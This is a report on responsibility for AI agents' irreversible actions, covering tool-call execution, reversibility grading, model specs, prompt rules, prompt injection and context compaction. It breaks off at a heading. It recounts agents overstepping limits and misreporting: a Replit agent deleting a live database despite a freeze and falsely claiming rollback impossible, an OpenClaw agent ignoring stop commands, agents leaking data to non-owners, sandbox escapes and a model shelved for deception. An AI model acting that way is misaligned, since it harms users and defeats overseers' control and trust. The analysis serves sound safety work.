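# Who is responsible for stopping an AI agent's harmful and irreversible actions

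## How an agent's proposal becomes an act, and who takes part

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it take actions, such as changing a file, sending a message or moving money. The model itself produces only text. The software gives it a list of operations, called tools, and carries out the ones its text requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, 24 of which were released or substantially extended during 2024 and 2025.

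Unlike a chatbot's mistake, which usually does harm only when a person acts on it, an agent's mistake can do harm directly, and some of that harm is permanent.

Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant for its accounts and customer email. An employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice and to tell customers about a new price. A fraudster has changed the bank details on the invoice, so they no longer match the ones the firm has paid before. The assistant pays $4,800 to the new account, then emails every customer the wrong price. Nobody at the firm intended either act, and the firm can't simply cancel them.

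### From request to act

Before the employee types anything, the company that built the assistant has written a tool schema for each operation: a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it permits. It has usually also written a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request. What happens next is a loop, and two guides for programmers, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic's *How tool use works*, describe it in nearly the same way. For the invoice it runs like this:

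1. The builder's software sends the model the system prompt, the tool schemas, the employee's request and whatever the assistant has read so far, including the invoice.
2. The model returns a tool call, for example a request to use the transfer tool with the amount 4,800 and the account number printed on the invoice.
3. The builder's software reads the call and runs the matching code, which uses the firm's login to order the transfer from the bank.
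4. The software sends the bank's reply to the model, together with everything that came before.
5. The model returns another tool call, such as the email to customers, or a final answer to the employee, which ends the loop.

A tool call is only a proposal until some program executes it. The sample in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* contains little more than an identifier, the name of a tool and the inputs for it. Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI likewise places execution "on the application side". The $4,800 leaves the account because ordinary code, written by the builder, orders the bank to send it.

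Conventional software therefore always receives the request before it is carried out and could refuse it, change it or show it to a person, but the builder doesn't have to make it do any of these. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, the code looks up the name of the requested tool and, if it is the email tool, passes the model's chosen address and text straight to the email function, which in the sample only prints them. The lookup rejects only requests for tools that don't exist. If a builder put real email code into the same structure, the program would immediately send every email the model proposed.

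The builder's software does not always receive the agent's request before the tool runs. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the builder's software typically learns of these calls after they have finished. But according to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool traffic goes through tools that its customers define and run themselves. A firm's payment and email tools would normally be of this kind.

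Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, bases an argument about blame on this gap between proposal and execution. The argument uses Promise Theory, an account of how independent actors cooperate, whose central tenet is that no actor can make promises on another's behalf. Burgess derives a "Downstream Principle" from it: whoever receives something and is free to refuse it is responsible for accepting it. In Burgess's account, the model only makes a recommendation, so the integrator, whose software receives it, is responsible for acting on it. The agent's owner is responsible for the agent, and the end user has the final responsibility for using the whole chain.

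The first half of this argument fits how a proposal becomes an act. The second half is harder to accept because it treats the freedom to refuse a product as the freedom to refuse a particular transfer. The employee could have declined to use the assistant, but had no chance to decline the payment if the product did not display the tool call. The argument also gives little weight to the quality of the recommendation. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, instead says that the underlying model determines how strongly an agent tends toward harmful behavior, and the available tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. On that view, a company that trains a model prone to harmful behavior and a company that connects it to a bank account both contribute something necessary to the harm.

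### The parties and what they control

Five parties take part in the payment and the email.

| Party | What it controls | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its output | The company whose model produced the transfer call |
| Application builder | The system prompt, the tools, the code that executes calls and any checks in it | The company that sells the assistant |
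| Operator | The account on which the agent runs and the permissions that go with it | The firm |
| User | The task, and approval where the product requests it | The employee |
| Service provider | The system that carries out the action, with its own limits and cancellation rules | The bank and the email host |

The same word can refer to different parties in different sources. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith use "operators" for those "who build on our API", meaning the businesses that connect Anthropic's model to their own software. These are the application builders in the table. The EU's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarizes it, distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers, and the small firm would be a deployer. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic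 AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for the organization that adapts a model for a specific use, which is closer to the application builder. A contract or statute that puts a duty on "the operator" or "the deployer" can therefore apply to a different company than a reader expects.

One company or person may also hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, builds the product and hosts the virtual computer the agent works on. HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers, so the customer is part builder as well as operator. Perplexity makes the Comet browser, which gives it direct access to the environment in which the agent acts. A sole trader who connects an open-source agent framework to a personal mailbox is builder, operator and user at once.

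Staufer and colleagues observe that a company like OpenAI can in principle coordinate its safety precautions from the model through to the product, but most builders cannot, because they rent a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. HubSpot, for example, cannot foresee every use its customers will make of its agents, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues call the result "accountability diffusion". All the companies they studied had limited control over interactions with external tools.

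In the invoice case, different parties hold the information and the control needed to stop the payment. The firm has the supplier's old bank details in its records. The builder owns the code that could have compared them with the new ones. The model developer influences how readily the model stops when it sees an unexpected account number, but knows nothing about this supplier. The bank can hold a transfer but does not know what the employee meant to pay for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* makes the general point that no single actor has a complete picture of how the whole system works.

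### Degrees of reversibility

For the purpose of deciding who should stop it, an action is irreversible if the party who took it cannot cancel its effects by its own means at acceptable cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive". The paper also distinguishes the agent's context, which is the text the model has received, from the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting it short, but it can roll back the outside world only in part. For example, deleting a payment record from the context does not reverse the payment.

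Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale with five levels: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. For an action to count as restorable, the system must hold a complete record of the earlier state, the actor must have the authority to put that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Ordinary office actions spread out across this scale:

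- A saved draft of an email is restorable. The assistant can delete it and nobody outside has read it.
- A sent email is irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipients may already know what it said. The firm can send a correction, but some customers will have read the wrong price.
- A card payment is compensable when the merchant will refund it at a known cost. If the merchant refuses and the payer has to open a dispute, recovery depends on an outside process, and the payment becomes hard to recover.
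- An instant bank transfer is hard to recover at best, since the sender cannot pull the money back alone. It becomes irreversible in practice once the recipient has moved the money out of reach.
- Deletion without a backup is irreversible, because no record of the earlier state exists. The same deletion with a sound backup can be restorable.

The grade therefore applies to each action in its circumstances rather than to the tool. The same email tool can send a reminder to the employee's own inbox or a wrong price to every customer. So Waghmare and Sufi let a call's inputs change its grade, and they assign the worst grade to any call their software does not recognize.

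Grading tools still depends partly on judgment. Of the 536 tools labeled from 20 collections, 333 were marked "no effect" and 115, about a fifth, "irreversible". When Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the existing labels, and 67 were stricter. Much of the gap came from differing assumptions, such as whether to count the chance that an outsider would observe a change. This is poor agreement for a scale meant to be used in deciding which calls need a person's consent, though the draft labels tended to err toward leniency, which a cautious builder can correct for.

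*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores actions from 0 to 1 instead of using named levels. An action with an exact inverse scores a weight *w*. An action that someone can only compensate for scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is what the compensation fails to restore. If *w* is 1 and *loss* is 0.2, the score is 0.8. An action with an external side effect scores zero. Under both schemes, a later attempt at repair earns no credit once a message such as the customer email has reached outsiders.

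### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available measurement. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Claude, Anthropic's model, classified each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

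At that rate, about one call in 125 is irreversible, so a check that applied only to irreversible calls would rarely interrupt work. The rate is a much poorer measure of how much harm agents do, because emailing every customer counts as one call, just as reading a file does.

The study's 0.8% figure has several limitations. It covers one provider. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not inspect the data by hand, and they could not always tell a real action from a test. They saw calls in isolation, so they could not identify a harmful sequence of harmless-looking steps. They also sampled calls rather than deployments, so agents that make many calls weigh heavily in the total, and software engineering alone accounted for nearly half. A coding agent may edit a file hundreds of times in one job, while an accounts assistant might make a handful of calls, one of which moves money. For the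 small firm, the share of irreversible actions is probably well above 0.8%. The figures for human involvement are probably too reassuring as well, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none.

Agent tool use is also shifting from reading and analyzing data to changing things outside the agent. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and used download counts to estimate their use. Over that period, tools that make such changes grew from 27% to 65% of estimated use. This does not show that irreversible actions grew in the same proportion, because most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, and a download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool. But because the mix of tools is changing so quickly, a figure from early 2026 is a weak guide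 to later years.

### Preventing and paying

Being responsible for the $4,800 can mean having had a duty to prevent the payment or having a duty to bear the loss. These duties often fall on different parties. An insurer may pay for a theft it could not have stopped, and a builder may have been the party that could most easily have stopped the transfer, even though its contract leaves the whole loss with the firm.

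The duties still affect each other. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), whoever bears the loss when an action goes wrong decides how much to invest in preventing it. The book draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, which holds that liability should rest with the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, often called the cheapest cost avoider. When several parties could each reduce the harm, a rule that spares one of them entirely gives that party too little reason to take care. The book argues that current rules do this with agents by exposing the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users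 lack practical control.

The cheapest cost avoider may differ between the assistant's two mistakes. The builder could write a few lines of code, once for all its customers, to compare the account number on an invoice with the last one the firm paid. A similar comparison would catch the wrong price only if the firm had recorded the right one somewhere the assistant's software could read.

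## What model developers can prevent through training

The model developer trains the model months before the fraudulent invoice exists, so it cannot foresee the $4,800 transfer. But it can train the model to ask the employee about an unfamiliar account number instead of calling the payment tool. The bank then receives no order until the employee answers. Every product that uses the model inherits this tendency, including products whose builders added no safeguards of their own.

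### Written rules on irreversible actions

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and train their models to follow it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company has since replaced, requires the model to "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones". Side effects include purchases, emails and file deletions. The model should prefer steps it can reverse itself over steps the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run.

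In one example in that version, a user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional email. OpenAI approves of an answer in which the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the old messages so the user can recover them, and disapproves of one in which the assistant starts deleting at once.

A model that asked about every step would be useless for long tasks. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The 2025 version therefore has the model and the user agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. For example, an assistant booking a business trip confirms the dates and a $4,000 budget once and then makes the reservations. OpenAI also warns that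 if the scope is too narrow, users who must confirm trivial steps may start approving everything automatically.

When the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI instructs the model to minimize the irreversible losses it expects from a misunderstanding. OpenAI gives no formula, but the instruction can be expressed as one. Let *p* be the chance that the model has misread the task or the facts, *L* the unrecoverable loss that would result, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. If the user would catch the mistake, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If the $4,800 would be unrecoverable and a question would take $2 of the employee's time, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 2/4,800, or about 0.04%. For a saved draft, *L* is close to zero, so the assistant should write it without asking.

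OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment where their instructions run out. The new version includes an example that is almost exactly the invoice case, described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026): an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed. An assistant that behaved this way would have stopped the transfer to the fraudster if it could see the supplier's old details.

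The new version of the Model Spec also lets users and application builders explicitly override the principle on side effects. OpenAI moved it from root level, where nobody can override a principle in a conversation, to user level, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the two latest versions. The model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or that affect other people more negatively than social norms allow.

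Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the move but reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for a user who knowingly accepts a risk, but less clearly so for builders. A system prompt that forbids confirmation questions would previously have conflicted with a root-level principle, but now it may prevail unless the requirement for specific permission rules out such a blanket instruction.

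Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* relies less on ranked rules, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. But the two companies want much the same thing when an action could be harmful or irreversible. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions during autonomous work, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. They also recognize that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so they suggest that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible.

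Mowshowitz mainly complains that many examples in the new Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The invoice example is arguably one of them, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and few employees would resent being asked about them. A first invoice from a new supplier is harder because there are no old details to compare. The email to customers is also harder, since an unusually low price could be a typo or a sale.

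### Training a model to pause

To make a model follow a published rule, the developer has to adjust the model's weights, usually in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it collects conversations that go the way it wants, such as the one that ends with an offer to archive the email, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, often in simulated mailboxes, shops or code repositories. A person, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

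A model learns when to pause from how its actions are scored in training. If an agent managing a user's mailbox is scored only on whether the mailbox ends up tidy, deleting messages earns as much as archiving them, and stopping to ask the user earns nothing. To teach restraint, the developer has to subtract points for deletions the user did not approve. It also has to subtract some for needless questions, or the model will learn to ask about everything. Balancing these penalties is a commercial decision as well as a safety one, because customers notice interruptions every day but rarely, if ever, notice a prevented disaster.

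Training only partly achieves what the documents describe. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions, OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The invoice example therefore shows the behavior OpenAI is aiming for. A builder can find out how often a given model asks about changed bank details only by testing it.

### Tests before release

Developers can run such tests before anyone connects the model to a real account. An early method was ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. They had GPT-4 imitate the responses of tools such as email and banking software, so a mistaken call did no damage. Even the safest agent they tested failed in 23.9% of cases, but the models they used are now three years old.

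A much more recent result concerns one kind of overreach, an agent's use of access that nobody meant it to have. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be closed off from other systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5.

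The rate for Mythos fell by more than 90% between the two versions. The comparison does not separate the effect of training from other differences between the versions, but Anthropic controlled those differences too. A builder who switched from the older model to the newer one would probably have got a much more restrained agent without writing any code. The 3.1% rate was measured in a weakened sandbox, which gave the model openings that a well-built product would close, so it does not estimate how often the model oversteps in ordinary use. It also does not cover mistakes that an agent makes with access it legitimately has, such as paying the wrong account.

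Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. If a model holds back because it has recognized a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in real use. OpenAI tries to prevent this with a principle that remains at root level. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real" even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's reason is that safety measurements are accurate only if the model behaves the same way in training, in tests and in use.

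A developer can withhold a model that does poorly in safety tests. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, so unauthorized action was only part of the reason.

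Only the developer can withhold a model from every product, since a builder can remove it only from its own. This is a crude measure, because it denies the model both to a firm that would have let it read its calendar and to a firm that would have given it a bank login.

### Agents with real mailboxes

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how trained restraint works when there are few other safeguards. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with live agents and were encouraged to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, stored memory and messaging. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four of the six named agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any command on their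 machines, use their tools without restriction, and rewrite the files that held their own operating instructions.

Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions. In the terms used here, the owner is the operator and in part the builder. In the most destructive case, a researcher who was not the owner emailed a secret to an agent named Ash and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash offered to reset the entire email account, checked once more after the researcher agreed, and went ahead. The reset wiped the email setup on Ash's machine, and the owner had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but it was still in the mailbox on the email company's server.

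Training a model to seek confirmation before destructive actions is of limited use if the model can't tell who is entitled to give it. Ash asked for confirmation before the reset, as the behavior documents recommend, but the researcher who gave it wanted the message gone and had no authority over the email account. The owner, who stood to lose the use of the account, had no say.

The agents generally ran commands, transferred files and listed their contents for people who were not their owners, and usually refused only when a request looked openly suspicious. One researcher made up an urgent deadline and got the agent Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. Neither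 these disclosures nor the wrong price sent to the firm's customers can be undone.

Some attempts failed, with the agents refusing to help forge an email's sender in one case and resisting a researcher's manipulation in another. The results suggest that training had taught the models to recognize requests that sound harmful much better than requests whose harm depends on who is asking. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which assistant models tended by default to put usefulness ahead of avoiding harm, although explicit instructions could reliably shift that preference.

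The researchers were surprised at how readily the agents asked their owners for detailed instructions, even after an owner had told one of them to act autonomously. Yet the same agents then carried out strangers' requests without consulting the owner at all, so the problem was not a general lack of questions.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for single convincing counterexamples in an early-stage system, with participants who were trying to cause trouble. They did not try to measure a failure rate. Ash and Jarvis both ran on Kimi K2.5, but testers tried different things on each, so the cases cannot show which model is safer. Developers have since released stronger models. The problem of authority is likely to outlast those models in some form, because an email address or display name does not prove who is writing.

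### A small error rate over many actions

Suppose training reduced the rate of harmful mistakes to one action in a thousand. A million actions would still include 1,000 mistakes. How many were permanent would depend on which actions went wrong. If the mistakes were spread evenly across all tool calls, about eight would be permanent, based on Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible. If the actions were all instant bank transfers, most of the 1,000 mistakes could be hard or impossible to recover from.

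At the same rate, if the small firm's assistant makes 50 payments a month, or 600 a year, the firm should expect 0.6 mistaken payments a year. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%.

That calculation understates the risk from agents because it treats their mistakes as independent. All the products that use one model share its weaknesses, so a confusing invoice layout could mislead agents at thousands of firms in the same week. A fraudster can also keep rewriting an invoice until a version works and then send it to everyone, so the average error rate offers little reassurance against deliberate fraud.

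Showing that a model's failure rate is low enough also takes a lot of testing. A model that fails on average once in a thousand trials has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. So after 3,000 flawless trials, a developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million flawless trials, all representative of how customers will use the model.

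### Facts the developer does not have

Representative trials are hard to design because the developer doesn't know the customers' circumstances. Comparing *p* × *L* with *c* requires facts about a particular firm, and training can only give the model general expectations. A model can learn from training that changed bank details often indicate fraud and that emails are hard to take back. It still won't know whether a particular supplier changed banks last week, how much a wrong price would cost the firm, or whether an address belongs to one colleague or to a list of 5,000 customers. A database named "main" may hold a company's live records or a disposable copy for testing, and the same tool call would delete either.

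The model may not know whom it is working for. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec notes that a model in another company's application "has no way of knowing" whether there is an end user distinct from the company that built the application.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, application developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. OpenAI has an interest in how responsibility is divided, and its description doesn't settle who is liable when the model crosses a boundary it was trained to respect. But the division matches what each party knows fairly well. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI also recommends that application developers give the model enough information about each tool to judge its possible side effects.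 Its example is a tool for running commands, which the model should use differently on a user's own computer than in a disposable test environment.

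## What instructions in the prompt can prevent

The builder and the firm can use written instructions to tell the agent what it can't learn from training, such as what the firm wants done when a supplier's bank account changes. For example, the builder could add "Never pay a new account without asking" to the system prompt.

### How a written rule affects the model

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of the text it has received and choosing among them. The system prompt is part of that text, so it shifts the probabilities. The payment rule makes a question to the employee more likely and a call to the transfer tool less likely. But the call is still possible, and if the model writes it, the builder's code will carry it out unless a check in the code stops it.

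The software labels each piece of text by its source, and developers train models to give some sources priority when instructions conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists the sources from highest to lowest priority as the system prompt, the user, conversation history and tool results. Only training maintains this order. A model can still give too much weight to the lower-ranked request, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

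The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models learn fewer than five ranks. If the firm's finance director and a branch manager both have rules in the system prompt, no label gives the director's rule priority.

Customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can keep standing instructions in files that the agent reads at the start of each session. In its documentation, Anthropic calls these files "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the agent will follow them strictly. It directs customers to software checks if they need to block an action regardless of what the model decides.

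### The payment rule in the invoice case

If the rule works, the model reads the invoice, looks up the account the firm last paid for this supplier and finds that the account numbers differ. It writes a question to the employee instead of a tool call. The employee phones the supplier, which stops the fraud.

The model needs the lookup because it can't apply a rule about new accounts without knowing the old ones. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models with company rules in the system prompt but without the facts needed to apply them. People reviewed all 600 recorded runs. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, broke the rules in 51 of 60 risky cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, still broke them in 15 of 60. Rewording the rules would not have supplied the missing facts.

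The rule is also ambiguous. "New account" could mean a new supplier or new details for an old one, and it's unclear whom the model should ask. A model could follow the rule literally by emailing the address on the invoice, where the fraudster would confirm the number. A better rule would have the model compare the account with the last one paid. If the numbers differ or there is no earlier payment, the model would show the employee what it found and wait.

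Adding detail can make instructions less effective, though. Anthropic advises customers to keep each instruction file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. A builder who adds a paragraph after every mishap may therefore cover more cases with a policy that works less well in each.

A correct exception to a rule can make a model more likely to break the rule later. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested small models that decide whether to release an item. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning broke its policy in 84 of 1,536 episodes when the earlier item was ordinary, and in 813 when the earlier item resembled a prohibited one but was allowed under the policy. In the firm's case, the employee might approve one supplier's genuine change of bank, and the model might then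 treat the next changed account as approved too. The effect could be much smaller in the larger models that commercial assistants use, and a countermeasure in the same study eliminated the violations.

### When the employee's request conflicts with the rule

Suppose the employee writes, "Pay this today, no questions." The system prompt should take precedence. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work at the AI security company HiddenLayer, provide the best broad test of whether it does in *IH-Benchmark*. They tested 32 model configurations five times each on 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 of which contained a conflict between instructions. When a user's request conflicted with a system rule, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average.

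Models obeyed a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one tool. They obeyed restrictions on a tool's inputs, the type of rule closest to the payment rule, 91.5% of the time. A builder should therefore name the payment tool and the forbidden inputs instead of telling the model to take no action.

Firmer wording also helped. On a common set of 99 scenarios, average compliance rose from 78.3% when the prompt stated the rule plainly to 93.2% when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. These averages include weak models. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% across all the system rules and 100% on rules restricting tools and their inputs, so the choice of model can matter more than the wording.

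### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. On July 18 he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports. He then found that it had deleted his live database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

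Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and panicked when database queries came back empty.

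That explanation is weak evidence of the cause. The model generated it afterward in answer to Lemkin's questions, and the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but a day later he tried the rollback and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Anyone who took the agent at its word would have given up data that could be restored.

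By Lemkin's account, repeating an instruction didn't make the agent follow it. He tried another code freeze on July 20 and said the agent broke it seconds later. He posted that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in applications like Replit. He also said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something. In The Register's account, that remark follows a complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people and isn't about the deletion.

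Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these product changes depends on the agent obeying a better-worded instruction.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

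An agent also reads text from strangers, such as emails, web pages and invoices. In prompt injection, someone plants text there that the model mistakes for an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain a line that looks like a note from the firm's accounts department. The model receives this line and the firm's real instructions as one stream of text, and only the source labels and its training help it tell them apart.

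Models are worse at resisting planted instructions than at resisting users who push against a system rule. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models kept to the user's task 69.6% of the time when a tool result contained a conflicting instruction. They resisted planted requests for unauthorized actions more often (77.7%) than planted changes to the format or language of an answer (49.8%), so the overall average somewhat overstates the danger to the firm's money. Results varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 resisting every planted instruction in the test and Qwen 3 235B resisting only 5.4%.

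A warning in the system prompt helps some models. Average resistance rose from 63.4% with no warning to 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 stayed at about 5%. A builder can't assume a warning that works with one model will work with another.

The fraud in the invoice case doesn't require prompt injection. The changed account number is false information and doesn't tell the model to do anything, so an assistant that ignored every planted instruction could still pay the fraudster.

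### Rules lost when the software summarizes

A model can receive only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches the limit, the agent's software usually has a model summarize the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Programmers call this compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the model no longer receives that rule.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework used in *Agents of Chaos*, connected to her inbox. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". In posts quoted by Willison (2026), she wrote that this had worked well on a "toy inbox", but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent then lost her original instruction.

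Screenshots show the agent running commands to trash every message older than February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Accounts differ on how much Yue lost. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue's explanation covers only why the deletions started, not why the agent continued after she told it to stop. The software may not have passed her messages to the model in time, and they could have no effect until they reached it.

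Yue had tried the agent on the test inbox for weeks, a precaution many users would skip. But a small inbox may never trigger compaction, so success there was weak evidence of how the agent would behave on a large one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Before compaction, the model did not delete email without approval in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it did so in 30 of 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the user's instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. One possible reason is that a summary can also change the task, as in one session where it turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional and spam email.

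Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, including a ban on purchases over $100. The models took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes with no rule, 0% with the rule in view and 30% after compaction. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, compared with 6 points for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. "Never pay a new account without asking" is a company-specific rule, the more vulnerable kind.

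Where the rule was written mattered just as much. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction in the conversation, as Yue's was, but did not rise when it was in a system message that the software kept intact.

It is less certain how often real products lose rules. The summarizing models that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of such instructions on average, but most were open-weight models summarizing long texts into which the researchers had inserted the instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. However, the summaries dropped 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of the requirements for what to build. The 36.8% figure comes from a small sample, but it is more relevant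 to irreversible actions.

Salle and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model omits prohibitions from a summary because it keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without them. In their separate benchmark tests, summaries lost rules even though the software explicitly prompted the model to keep constraints. About one of three rules was missing after the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth. Lost rules can't explain all misconduct, though, because agents in those tests began cheating before the first summary.

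Chen fixed this failure by having the software store the rules separately and add them back after each summary. This brought violations back to 0% and used only about 47 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Claude Code similarly rereads a project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. Instructions that a user gives only in conversation don't get this protection.

### The case for writing rules anyway

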